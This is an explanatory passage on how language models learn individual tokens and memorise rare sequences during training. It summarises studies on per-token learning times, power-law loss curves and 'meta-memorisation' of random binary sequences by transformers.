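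The loss on a token typically stayed high for a while, dropped within a limited period and then stayed low. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the middle of the drop as the token's *learning time*. This time was about the same in runs that differed only in their random seed. After they lined up the drops, the curves for different tokens had nearly the same shape. Many tokens had early learning times and fewer and fewer had later ones, roughly following a power law. Combining one average drop with this distribution of learning times reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve.

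Part of this agreement is guaranteed, because the overall loss is the average of the token losses, so good fits to the token losses must average to a good fit to the overall loss. It is more informative that the individual drops are short and alike, which means the overall loss declines slowly because the drops happen at different times.

Rarer tokens were learned later on average, as the theories based on frequency predict. But so were tokens in computer code and tokens that can be predicted only from a long stretch of preceding text. Rare tokens may often be complex in these ways, and the study doesn't separate the effects of rarity and complexity. An artificial arithmetic task shows that complexity matters even when frequency is held constant. Expressions of ten different lengths were equally common in the data, and the model still learned the short ones first and the long ones last. In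 this task, the loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law.

Wang and colleagues also found steps when they varied model size instead of training time. They trained 60 models on 10 billion tokens each, and individual tokens became predictable at particular sizes. We would expect this if a model's size limits how many features it can hold. However, with a fixed amount of training, a larger model might also get further because it learns faster.

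The researchers identified text in which many tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and trained a model on more of it during that period. This made the loss on held-out text fall 11% faster. They chose the text for when its tokens are learned, not for its rarity, so the result doesn't show that training on rare material more often is always worthwhile.

### Rarer sequences need fewer presentations

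Most of the calculations so far assume that, until the network has fitted a rare pattern, each presentation of it is equally useful at any point in training. An experiment on memorisation contradicts this. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 random sequences of 100 zeros and ones. The kth most common sequence appeared 1/k times as often as the most common one. The sequences had no structure, so the networks could predict the next digit only by memorising them.

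The number of presentations a model needed before it predicted 90% of a sequence's digits correctly fell with rank k. It was proportional to k^(−0.7) for models with 12 layers and k^(−0.85) for models with one.

| Sequence 100 times rarer | Presentations needed | Time until memorised |
|---|---|---|
| If every presentation counted equally | the same | 100 times as long |
| Measured trend, 12 layers | 1/25 as many | 4 times as long |
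| Measured trend, one layer | 1/50 as many | twice as long |

All the sequences were random, so the rare ones were no easier than the common ones, but a model reached them later in training, when it had become better at memorising. Nguyen and colleagues call this *meta-memorisation*. They confirmed it by replacing all the sequences with new ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some sequences after seeing them once.

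In the one-layer models, the attention layer seems to learn a reusable way of identifying a sequence from its first digits, while the feed-forward layers store the sequences. When the researchers combined a model's attention weights from the end of training with its feed-forward weights from before the switch, the resulting model recalled some of the old sequences, which the fully trained model had forgotten. The attention weights had therefore stayed useful for both the old and new sequences.

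When frequencies are proportional to 1/k, doubling the training time would double the number of memorised sequences if every presentation were equally useful. The trend for 12-layer models implies about a tenfold increase instead. The trend ends when a model reaches its capacity, which happened at between half a bit and one bit per parameter. Larger models followed the same trend to rarer sequences before it ended.

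Random sequences contain no features that recur in new examples, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how fast a model learns a rare task that generalises. The researchers name mixtures of random and structured data as the next step. Such an experiment could help show whether a model learns rare features before it memorises the examples that contain them. If a model gets better at storing incidental details but not at learning rare features, it is most likely to memorise the rare examples it sees late in training. If it gets better at both, the outcome depends on which improves faster.
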